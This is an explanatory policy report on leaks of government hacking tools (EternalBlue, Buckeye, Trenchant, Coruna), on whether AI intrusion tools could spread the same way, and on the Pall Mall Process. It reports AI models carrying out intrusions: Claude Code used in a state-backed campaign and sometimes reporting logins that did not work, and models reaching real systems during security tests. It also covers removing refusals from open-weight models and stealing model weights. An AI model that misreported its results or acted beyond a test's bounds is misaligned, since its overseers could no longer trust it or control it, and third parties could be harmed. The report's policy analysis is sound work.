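# The spread of AI-enabled intrusion tools and the Pall Mall Process

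## How government hacking tools have leaked: EternalBlue and later cases

Governments write and buy software that their spies, soldiers and police use to break into computers and phones. Several times in the past decade, the owners of such software have lost control of it, and foreign intelligence services and criminal gangs have used it against hospitals, shipping companies and ordinary phone users. AI models can do a growing share of the work of an intrusion. The earlier leaks are the closest thing to evidence about who else will end up with the tools if states automate intrusion with AI.

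A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone use software in ways its owner did not intend. It is a zero-day until the software's maker has learned of it and fixed it. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, or CCICs, are intrusion tools and services offered on the market, of which spyware is the best known. The term comes from the Pall Mall Process, an initiative that Britain and France launched in 2024. Its texts use "proliferation" to mean uncontrolled spread that significantly widens access to intrusion tools and the potential for irresponsible use. An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go abroad.

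An AI-enabled intrusion tool is a system in which an AI model finds vulnerabilities, writes exploits or carries out steps of an intrusion, with or without human direction. The model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, so the provider can monitor its use and cut off access.

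### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that lets machines on a network share files and printers. The flaw allowed an attacker to run code on a remote computer. The US National Security Agency (NSA) discovered the flaw and wrote the exploit. The agency kept the flaw from Microsoft for more than five years so that it could use the exploit in its own intelligence operations.

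In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that it said came from the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a highly skilled team of spies that researchers identify with the NSA. The Shadow Brokers released samples and tried to auction the rest, but found no buyer. Once the NSA realised what the Shadow Brokers might have, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published their largest cache, which included EternalBlue. No one has publicly proved who they were or how they got the tools.

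WannaCry, a ransomware worm, began to spread four weeks later, on 12 May. It encrypted victims' files and demanded payment for the key, and each infected machine used EternalBlue to infect others automatically. Within days, Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. The outbreak might have gone further if Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, had not registered a web address that turned out to work as an off switch. Published estimates of the worldwide cost run above $8 billion; the White House said only that it was in the billions.

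The attack badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service (NHS), which was probably not a specific target. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that the attack disrupted about a third of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and infected nearly 600 family doctors' practices. In five areas, patients had to travel further for emergency care. The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000. The Department of Health and Social Care later estimated that the attack cost the NHS £92 million. In December 2017 the American and British governments blamed North Korea, and in 2018 US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok.

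NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid had no way to recover their files. The attackers had planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from offices in Ukraine through the networks of multinational companies such as the shipping line Maersk. In February 2018 the US and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, later put the damage at $10 billion. When US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, they put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. Russia has denied involvement in NotPetya, and North Korea has denied involvement in WannaCry.

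### How much of the damage the leak explains

Microsoft compared the EternalBlue leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military, and criticised intelligence agencies for stockpiling software flaws instead of reporting them. Others, including Alex Abdo of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, replied that Microsoft was shifting blame for its own defective product.

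The dates complicate both accounts. EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day when it leaked, because Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. The patch had been out for 59 days when WannaCry appeared and 105 days when NotPetya did. The National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation was running unpatched or unsupported Windows, and that most infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent warnings to install it. Owners of older systems such as Windows XP have a better excuse, because until 13 May, the day after WannaCry appeared, Microsoft gave fixes for those versions only to customers who paid for extended support.

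Yet there is good evidence that the leaked code greatly helped WannaCry spread. Security researchers found an almost identical version, in use since February 2017, that lacked EternalBlue. It moved between machines using stolen passwords and reached only a handful of organisations. The version with EternalBlue spread around the world in a day.

The case is weaker for NotPetya. It used EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit, but it also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, so it could spread to fully patched computers. The first infections came from the compromised accounting update, which did not depend on the NSA exploits. It is hard to say how much of the $10 billion in damage would have occurred without them. *The New York Times* also linked EternalBlue to a 2019 ransomware attack on the city of Baltimore, but Nicole Perlroth, one of the reporters,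 later wrote that the exploit had not been responsible.

The NSA's years of secrecy are a separate issue from the leak. If the agency had told Microsoft when it found the flaw, the fix would have reached most machines long before the Shadow Brokers had the exploit to publish, and users would not have had to hurry to install the March 2017 patch before attackers struck.

### The American process for disclosing or keeping a flaw

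The US government makes that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A version existed while the NSA was holding EternalBlue, but the White House published a full charter only in November 2017, after both attacks. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat alerts the other members, including the CIA, the FBI and the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce, State and the Treasury. Any agency with a stake has five business days to argue for disclosure or secrecy. A review board seeks consensus and votes if it finds none.

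Under the charter, the board should consider how many people use the product, how badly an attacker could hurt them, whether adversaries are likely to find the flaw themselves, and whether users would install a patch. It should weigh these against the intelligence the government would lose and the effect on its relations with companies and allies. If the board decides on disclosure, the agency normally tells the maker within seven business days. If it decides on secrecy, it reviews the flaw again every year. For EternalBlue, there would have been strong arguments for both choices. Windows ran on most of the world's office computers, which made the flaw important to fix but also made the exploit so valuable.

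### Buckeye: tools in foreign hands before the leak

The hardest of these judgements is how likely an adversary is to have the flaw already. In one documented case, others had a flaw that the NSA was still keeping secret. *Buckeye*, a 2019 study by the security company Symantec, describes an espionage group of that name, also known as APT3, which researchers link to China. It reports that the group was using variants of Equation Group tools by 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers' April 2017 release. The first known target was in Hong Kong, and an hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium.

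Buckeye had a variant of DoublePulsar, an NSA backdoor (a program that gives an intruder a lasting way in), but not EternalBlue. It delivered the backdoor with its own exploit tool, which combined two Windows flaws that were both zero-days at the time. Two of the NSA's leaked exploits also relied on one of these flaws, so the NSA and a rival could both exploit it for at least a year. Microsoft fixed that flaw in its March 2017 patch. Buckeye seems to have found the other flaw itself; Symantec reported it to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft fixed it in March 2019.

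The available evidence does not prove how Buckeye got the backdoor. Its copy supported newer versions of Windows than the one the Shadow Brokers later published, and had an extra layer of disguise that the original developers may have written. Buckeye never used the control software that came with the NSA's tools, which suggests that it had only a few pieces. Symantec considered it possible that Buckeye had rebuilt the tools from traces in network traffic, perhaps after watching an Equation Group attack. It thought the technical evidence gave less support to a raid on a badly secured server or a leak by an insider. If Buckeye did rebuild the tools from network traffic, a government can lose a tool by using it, and security at headquarters would not prevent that.

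Buckeye's known activity stopped in mid-2017, and US prosecutors charged three alleged members that November. But someone kept using the exploit tool and the backdoor, with different malware, until at least September 2018. Symantec could not tell whether this was Buckeye itself or another group to which Buckeye had passed the tools.

### The insider at Trenchant

Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, rose to be general manager of Trenchant, a company owned by the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds zero-days, writes exploits for them and sells only to the United States and its close allies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them for cryptocurrency to a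 Russian broker that advertises the Russian government among its customers. An earlier release, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, gives the number as "at least eight". On 24 February 2026 a federal judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison for theft of trade secrets.

The journalist Kim Zetter reconstructed the sales from court documents in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams, who had legitimate access, copied files to a portable drive, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sent them to the buyer under the name John Taylor. His first contract, in 2022, was for about $240,000, and one in December 2023 was for $2 million. Because a patch can make an exploit worthless, the contracts generally provided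 for further payments as long as the code kept working, and in one case for monthly support.

Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code, and it had Williams oversee the internal inquiry. The company later fired one of his subordinates, who says he stole nothing. In June 2025 Williams signed another contract, for $500,000, and sent the code days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft. By then he had discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians. Zetter found that he sold at least one more tool after learning this.

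On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury named the Russian buyer as Operation Zero and imposed sanctions on it, its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and companies. Officials believe one of the five, Oleg Kucherov, is a member of Trickbot, a gang behind ransomware attacks on American hospitals. The Treasury said Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*), but did not identify that user. *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, points out that the government was enforcing the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a statute against trade-secret theft, for the first time. Sanctions make a broker riskier to do business with, but they cannot recall code it has already sold.

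The size of the harm is in dispute. Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices, and they asked for $35 million in restitution. That figure matches an estimate Williams gave the FBI for just two of the tools, and the court awarded his former employers $10 million, as Zetter reported in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. His lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products rather than classified ones, that he had picked those least likely to do harm, and that nothing showed he knew the broker would resell them to a government. The company and the intelligence agencies described the damage in sealed statements, so outsiders cannot check either side's claims. CyberScoop notes that prosecutors have not accused Trenchant or L3Harris of any wrongdoing.

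The disclosure process probably could not have helped here. When the government reports a flaw, every copy of the exploit, including stolen ones, stops working on machines whose owners install the patch. Zetter has reported that the government disclosed 39 zero-days in 2023, the first year with a public count. But the charter allows agreements with private suppliers to limit what the government may disclose, and the board may never review exploits bought from a firm like Trenchant.

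### Coruna

The most recent case is Coruna, an exploit kit, which is a package that identifies a visitor's phone and selects the exploits that will work on it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 iPhone exploits, which combine into five complete sequences from web page to control of the phone. They cover versions of Apple's iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023.

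Google's researchers saw three groups use the kit during 2025. In February they captured parts of it from an operation by a customer of an unnamed surveillance company. In the summer they found the same code on many hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group served it only to selected iPhone users in one area. At the end of the year they found it on a large number of fake Chinese finance sites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone from any country. Criminals operating from China ran those sites for money. Their version searched phones for cryptocurrency wallets and the phrases that unlock them, and some comments in the code they added look as if a language model wrote them.

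Google Threat Intelligence Group writes that it is "unclear" how the kit passed from one user to the next, though the pattern suggests a second-hand market in exploits. A theft, or a single broker with three clients, would also explain it.

Google does not say who built Coruna either, but its Threat Intelligence Group found extensive notes in native English in the code. It also found that two of the exploits used flaws from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones that came to light in 2023. The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026), whose own employees were among Triangulation's targets, later compared the two programs. It concluded that the same author had written the exploits that attack the core of the operating system, known as kernel exploits, in both, and that Coruna was a maintained and updated version of the Triangulation framework. Kaspersky did not identify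 the author.

The evidence for an American connection is weaker. The phone-security firm iVerify, in *First Known Mass iOS Attack*, sees similarities between Coruna and earlier frameworks by groups affiliated with the US government. Two unnamed former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed Coruna at least in part, according to a report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, passed on speculation that a Trenchant employee had sold the kit to the Russian government. Any link to Williams is a guess. The dates would allow it, since he was selling from 2022 to 2025 and the newest parts of Coruna date from late 2023. But the court records do not describe what he stole, and they show him dealing with a broker rather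 than a government.

Events after Google's disclosure are much better documented. Apple has fixed the flaws, and the kit does not work on current versions of iOS, so the people at risk, as with WannaCry, are those with old software. There are still enough of them for criminals to make a business of infecting their phones. In November 2026 iVerify reported 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 consumer scans, and about three quarters of all its detections involved criminals using Coruna or a similar kit, DarkSword (Smalley, 2026, *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*). The rate for all iPhones could well be lower, because people who scan their phones for spyware may have more reason than most to suspect it. DarkSword spread even faster than Coruna, and a newer version was on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week of DarkSword's disclosure in March (Pogorelec,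 2026, *An Instagram ad was all it took*).

Criminals now buy advertising to find their victims. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) tied more than 480 advertising domains to one operation that used kits from the two families between May and November 2026 to target users in over 47 countries. On 30 November, WhatsApp announced that it would require everyone with a vulnerable version of iOS to update, even if it had seen no sign of an attack on their phone. The company did not say which malware prompted the decision, but The Hacker News considers kits like Coruna and DarkSword the likely reason (*WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS*, 2026).

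## Whether AI hacking tools would spread in the same way

Losing an AI hacking tool could be worse than losing EternalBlue if four premises are true. The first is that states are building or buying AI tools that carry out intrusions. The second is that those tools can leak through theft, insiders, resale or copying. The third is that a leaked AI tool would stay useful for longer than a leaked exploit, because a patch ends an exploit's use against updated machines while a model can look for new flaws. The fourth is that outsiders would not soon have gained the same ability without the leak.

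The claim about outsiders is the weakest. Models that anyone can download have recently matched the measured hacking ability of the best commercial models within about six months. A leak could still do harm, but mainly by giving other people the ability sooner.

### What states have and are buying

Governments say little about their intrusion tools, and less about the AI in them. Britain is more open than most. It created an offensive unit, the National Cyber Force, in 2020, and in 2023 the force published an account of how it operates. The force also funded *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis et al., 2026), a collection in which Pia Hüsch and Charles Coventry argue that the most plausible way to bring in private companies is to give them warrants for hacking that would otherwise be illegal. That would give firms like Trenchant more intrusion tools, whether or not the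 tools used AI.

The American evidence is more direct. In its July 2025 budget law, Congress set aside $250 million to expand AI work at Cyber Command, the military's force for attacking and defending networks, without specifying how much was for attack. That November, Forbes reported that the command had signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with Twenty, a start-up whose job advertisements described AI tools for offensive operations. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) urges the United States to go much faster and achieve "cyber overmatch". Booz Allen, a large defence contractor, has a commercial interest in that advice.

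A state can also use a commercial model. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Only a handful of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes reported logins that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could use to test its account, but if the account is roughly right, a state ran a largely automated campaign without building or stealing a model. Booz Allen writes that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese operators had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government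 organisations in one Asian country.

### What the models can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested whether models could break into a simulated company network. The network had stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

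The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. By comparison, Williams's first contract for stolen exploit code was worth about $240,000.

But the test left out much of what protects a real company. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. One set of Windows protections was off, and the machines lacked recent patches. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. However, Zorz notes that a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

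The models also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users, so the test is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do. It better reflects what would be available to a government with special access or someone who had stolen the weights.

The best result eight months earlier was much weaker. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model completed the simulation in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. A later version completed it in six of ten attempts.

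Some targets are still too hard for these models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes challenges that require the model to find zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of those rated hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top difficulty category.

### How a tool could get out

An AI intrusion tool includes a model, the software that directs the model and connects it to other programs, and often a stock of exploits. An insider could take any of these.

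Model weights have leaked before. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Neither model was an intrusion tool, and a government would presumably share a secret one with far fewer people. But the Mistral leak, like Williams's thefts from Trenchant, came from someone with legitimate access, which is hard to prevent by strengthening security against outsiders. No state is publicly known to have lost the weights of an AI intrusion tool.

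A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without the file, by training its own model on the original's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. The method threatens commercial models more than secret ones, because the rival needs many answers and only the operators of a secret model can get answers from it.

Sceptics can reply that weights are much harder to steal and use than an exploit. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. That would be slow to send out over a monitored network, but it fits on a portable drive like the one Williams used. Hardware is the bigger obstacle. WannaCry ran on the office computers it infected, while a model of that size needs a server with several specialised chips, and such a server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Cloud companies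 rent these servers by the hour, and an intelligence service or a rich ransomware gang could buy its own. The thief could then sell access to the model without handing over the file, so attackers who couldn't afford the hardware could still use it.

AI tools can be harder to copy from traces of an attack than older tools such as EternalBlue. Buckeye may have rebuilt NSA tools from such traces, but an AI agent can run on its operator's servers and send only commands and code to the target. A defender who records the attack may capture an exploit, and could reuse it, but does not get the model that wrote it.

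If the state uses a company's hosted model, its staff may never hold the weights, and the provider can cut off access. Operation Zero's customers cannot lose the code they bought in this way. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the campaign against the thirty organisations, but only after some of the break-ins. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, says attackers are using "illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

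Developers lose all of this control once they release a model's weights. De Gregorio (2025) explains in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that someone who runs a model privately can ignore the developer's usage limits and monitoring, and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Some models have few refusals to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received.

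Control can also fail in a way that has no close parallel in the earlier leaks, when a model reaches real systems during a security test. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did this during the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Those incidents could hurt outsiders, but they did not give anyone else the models.

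### How long a leaked tool would stay useful

Microsoft's patch stopped EternalBlue on every machine where it was installed. But an AI tool can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this on the Firefox browser for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They used GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working exploits for six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

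This was a controlled test, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief*, and it began with flaws that other people had found. It shows that a leaked model could keep producing exploits as long as software makers keep publishing fixes before users get them. It doesn't show whether the model could also keep finding zero-days. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* says that Mythos found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, so at least the best models can find them today.

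But models go out of date too. Defenders can use newer models to find the flaws that an old one would have found. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large software makers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in one month. Attack techniques also improve. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into a network that its successors broke into every time. A thief who could not improve a stolen model would soon have a second-rate tool for attacking well-defended networks.

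Most victims are not well defended. Attackers could use a stolen model against the outdated phones that Coruna still infects and the devices of anyone slow to install the next patch. An AI tool therefore seems likely to stay useful longer than a single exploit, but how much longer depends on how quickly its targets install updates.

### Whether others would have the ability anyway

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in the hope that a head start would help defenders. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, the company gave access to roughly fifty organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. According to the same article, Mythos turned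 a set of Firefox vulnerabilities into 181 working exploits, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Chauvin, Barry and colleagues, 2026). It concluded that the jump in Mythos's ability to write exploits was real, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice. Project Glasswing's members reported many more vulnerabilities, but spending on the search had also surged, and that would turn up more vulnerabilities with almost any model.

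Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically to hack. The Cloud Security Alliance stresses that the model's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. That makes the ability hard to keep secret, because any company that builds a model that is better at programming is likely to make it better at hacking too.

In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on its hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this finding did not predict whether open-weight models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a different index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six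 to seven months before. Because the tests differ, the two estimates cannot show whether the gap has widened since July.

Hacking ability may lag a little behind other skills. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured general ability on 3 December and put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These scores are only a rough guide to what a model can do in a real network, where one step it cannot manage may stop the whole attack.

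Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that progress in open models means governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users. That goes too far if it means that delay is worthless, since a six-month delay is more than three times as long as users had to install the EternalBlue patch before WannaCry. But progress in open models does mean that an outsider who misses a leaked tool today can probably download something comparable fairly soon. That was not true of EternalBlue, and WannaCry had barely spread before it used that exploit.

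Rival states may need a leak even less. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that the major powers in signals intelligence have probably had abilities like those of Mythos for years, because they employ thousands of people. On this view, AI mainly makes hacking cheaper. If so, a stolen tool would save a large intelligence service some labour, but it would be more useful to a small state or criminal gang that could not hire the staff.

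Many criminals do not need anything so advanced. In late November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Cheap open models and freely available attack software were enough. Earlier that month the agency's head, Richard Horne, had said that the danger came from old vulnerabilities, which attackers could now find and exploit on a much larger scale. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, is more worried by October's run of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October" and saw as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But a rise in disclosures partly reflects defenders finding flaws. As long as old weaknesses let attackers in, a secret government tool would help them most against the minority of targets that have fixed those weaknesses.

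### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a state's secret tool is 12 months ahead of the best public models, and that open-weight models trail those public models by another six months. Without a leak, anyone could download an equivalent about 18 months after the state finished its tool. If the tool leaked on the day it was finished, whoever got it would have it about 18 months early.

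The 12-month lead is the least certain part, because no public evidence shows how far ahead any state is. A government that relies on commercial models may be ahead only while a company withholds its best model from the public. Anthropic released a related public model, Fable 5, about two months after it announced Mythos Preview. With a two-month lead, the same leak would bring access forward by eight months.

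The date of the leak matters as much. EternalBlue was still extremely valuable when it leaked, even though it was years old. In this example, an AI tool that leaked after a year would give outsiders a gain of only six months, and after 18 months they would gain nothing from the model itself. Time spent finding hardware and learning to run the tool would reduce the gain further. The gain is also smaller for attackers who have an earlier route to the same ability. An attacker who can get around the safeguards on a hosted public model, or buy access from a reseller, has to wait only 12 months without a leak.

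The period would be longer if open-weight developers fell further behind or stopped publishing their best models, perhaps because of controls on model weights. With a lag of 12 months instead of six, the leak would bring access forward by two years. The period would also be longer if the state had given its model something that public models lack, such as training on records of its own past operations. If the thief also took the state's unused exploits, those could stay valuable after the model was obsolete, until someone else found the flaws.

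## The Pall Mall Process: what it asks of governments and companies

Britain and France are using the Pall Mall Process to try to agree rules for the trade in intrusion tools. It has produced three non-binding texts: a declaration (2024), a code of practice for governments (2025) and guidelines for companies (2026). All three assume a market in which sellers can vet customers and customers can choose more careful sellers. That assumption fits spyware well but leaked tools less well, and it leaves the status of most AI models uncertain.

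### Vendors and middlemen

Many governments buy intrusion tools because building and maintaining their own is hard. Chatham House (2024) found that states often use the tools they buy in ways that violate human rights law or undermine international norms. For spyware alone, *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped the connections between 435 entities in 42 countries.

According to Lawfare, the trade includes not only spyware but also exploit marketplaces, hackers for hire and "initial access brokers", who sell access to other people's networks. Middlemen connect many of these businesses. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) calls brokers and resellers essential to the supply chain and treats the secrecy around them as a gap in current policy. Operation Zero, which bought the exploits Peter Williams stole from Trenchant, is one such broker. After one or two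 resales, a tool's developer may not know who is using it.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the United States began by targeting commercial spyware with sanctions, export controls and visa restrictions, while Britain and France sought principles for all types of commercial hacking tools.

### The London declaration, February 2024

The process began at Lancaster House in London on 6 February 2024. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025) reproduces the declaration, which lists 26 participating states, one of them added a year later, along with the African Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Google, Meta and Microsoft also took part. The participants promised little beyond further talks, but their annex of working definitions still matters.

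The annex defines commercial cyber intrusion capabilities (CCICs) as tools and services that "cyber intrusion companies" make available, plus "similar high-end capabilities developed by other companies". A cyber intrusion company is a business that offers off-the-shelf products or services for penetrating or interfering with computer systems, for commercial benefit. Examples include exploit sellers, spyware makers and firms that hack on a client's behalf. The annex excludes some defensive work, such as security testing with the owner's consent and bug bounties, which are rewards that companies pay to people who report flaws in their products. It describes its definitions as illustrative and not binding.

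### The Paris Code of Practice, April 2025

A second conference, in Paris on 3 and 4 April 2025, brought together 45 states and international organisations, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025). It produced the Code of Practice for States, which 21 governments backed at first. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), updated on 25 April, lists 25, and the total had reached 27 by November 2026.

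The Code defines irresponsible use as use that threatens security, human rights or a stable cyberspace, "without appropriate safeguards and oversight in place" or in conflict with international law or the UN's agreed framework for state behaviour. This wording is ambiguous and could mean that a threat to human rights is irresponsible only if safeguards are missing or the use conflicts with the law or the UN framework. A government accused of spying on a journalist would probably prefer that reading. The Code then states more firmly that nobody should use CCICs to target people on discriminatory grounds or to violate their rights.

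The Code defines proliferation as uncontrolled spread that significantly widens access and the potential for irresponsible use. The spread does not have to be intentional, so the definition can include a theft as well as a reckless sale. It would probably not include a sale to one carefully supervised police force.

The supporters arranged their commitments under four pillars:

- Accountability: national rules for CCICs, export controls, the exclusion of irresponsible vendors from government contracts, penalties for misuse, and help for victims.
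- Precision: a limit on government use to necessary and lawful purposes, and training for the people who use the tools.
- Oversight: a recorded authorisation process and independent review of government use.
- Transparency: a better understanding of suppliers, and some openness about how governments buy and regulate the tools.

The wording is often soft. Of the 47 practices listed under these pillars, 17 ask supporters only to explore opportunities to do something.

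AI appears only once, in paragraph 2.b of the preface, and not in any of the 47 practices. The paragraph says that AI improves defence, but warns that new technologies such as AI are "likely to increase the availability of cyber intrusion tools and services" and to make them harder to monitor and regulate.

### What the Code does about leaks

Under paragraph 10.a.iv, governments should encourage everyone involved in making, trading or using CCICs, including their own agencies, to maintain "a robust ICT [information and communications technology] security perimeter" and so prevent "unintended dissemination". A perimeter defends against outsiders, but Williams was an insider who took code from a network with no internet connection. Buckeye may have rebuilt the NSA's tools without accessing the agency's computers. Controls on what trusted staff can copy would have been more useful against Williams,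 but the Code does not mention them.

In paragraph 10.b, supporters commit to reducing the risk that former government hackers will use their skills irresponsibly. Both practices listed under it involve "exploring opportunities", one for controls on researchers who work under government contracts and the other for ways to reward good conduct and deter bad. A government could respond by requiring former staff to wait before working for a foreign buyer, or by doing almost nothing.

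Paragraph 11.b.i asks each state to define a process for deciding what to do about the vulnerabilities it discovers. The American Vulnerabilities Equities Process meets this request, but a much weaker process would too, because the Code sets no criteria or deadlines and does not favour disclosure. Even the unpublished version the United States had while the NSA was holding EternalBlue might have met it.

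The Code's most surprising omission is a call for governments and companies that lose a tool to warn the maker of the software it attacks. The NSA warned Microsoft once it realised what the Shadow Brokers might have, and without that warning there might have been no patch to install before WannaCry. Governments and companies would give up comparatively little by promising to do the same, because a flaw that strangers can already exploit is worth less as a secret. The promise would work equally well for flaws found by an AI tool.

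### The guidelines for industry, November 2026

The Code is addressed to governments, so its supporters still had to agree on what to ask of companies. Britain and France opened a consultation on 20 November 2025, as the UK government announced in *UK and France seek views on commercial cyber intrusion industry practices*. The guidelines followed at the third conference on 11 November 2026.

Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that 14 governments endorsed the guidelines at a conference attended by representatives of 43 countries. The endorsers included the two sponsors, Britain and France, along with the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. At least 13 of the Code's 27 supporters therefore did not endorse the guidelines, and it is not clear why.

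The guidelines apply to businesses that develop, sell or finance CCICs. Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, and keep systems for monitoring and reporting abuse. If serious misuse is a credible risk, they should stop both sales and support. Losing support could hurt a customer badly, because patches steadily make exploits less useful. Companies are asked only to "consider" remedies for victims of human rights abuses.

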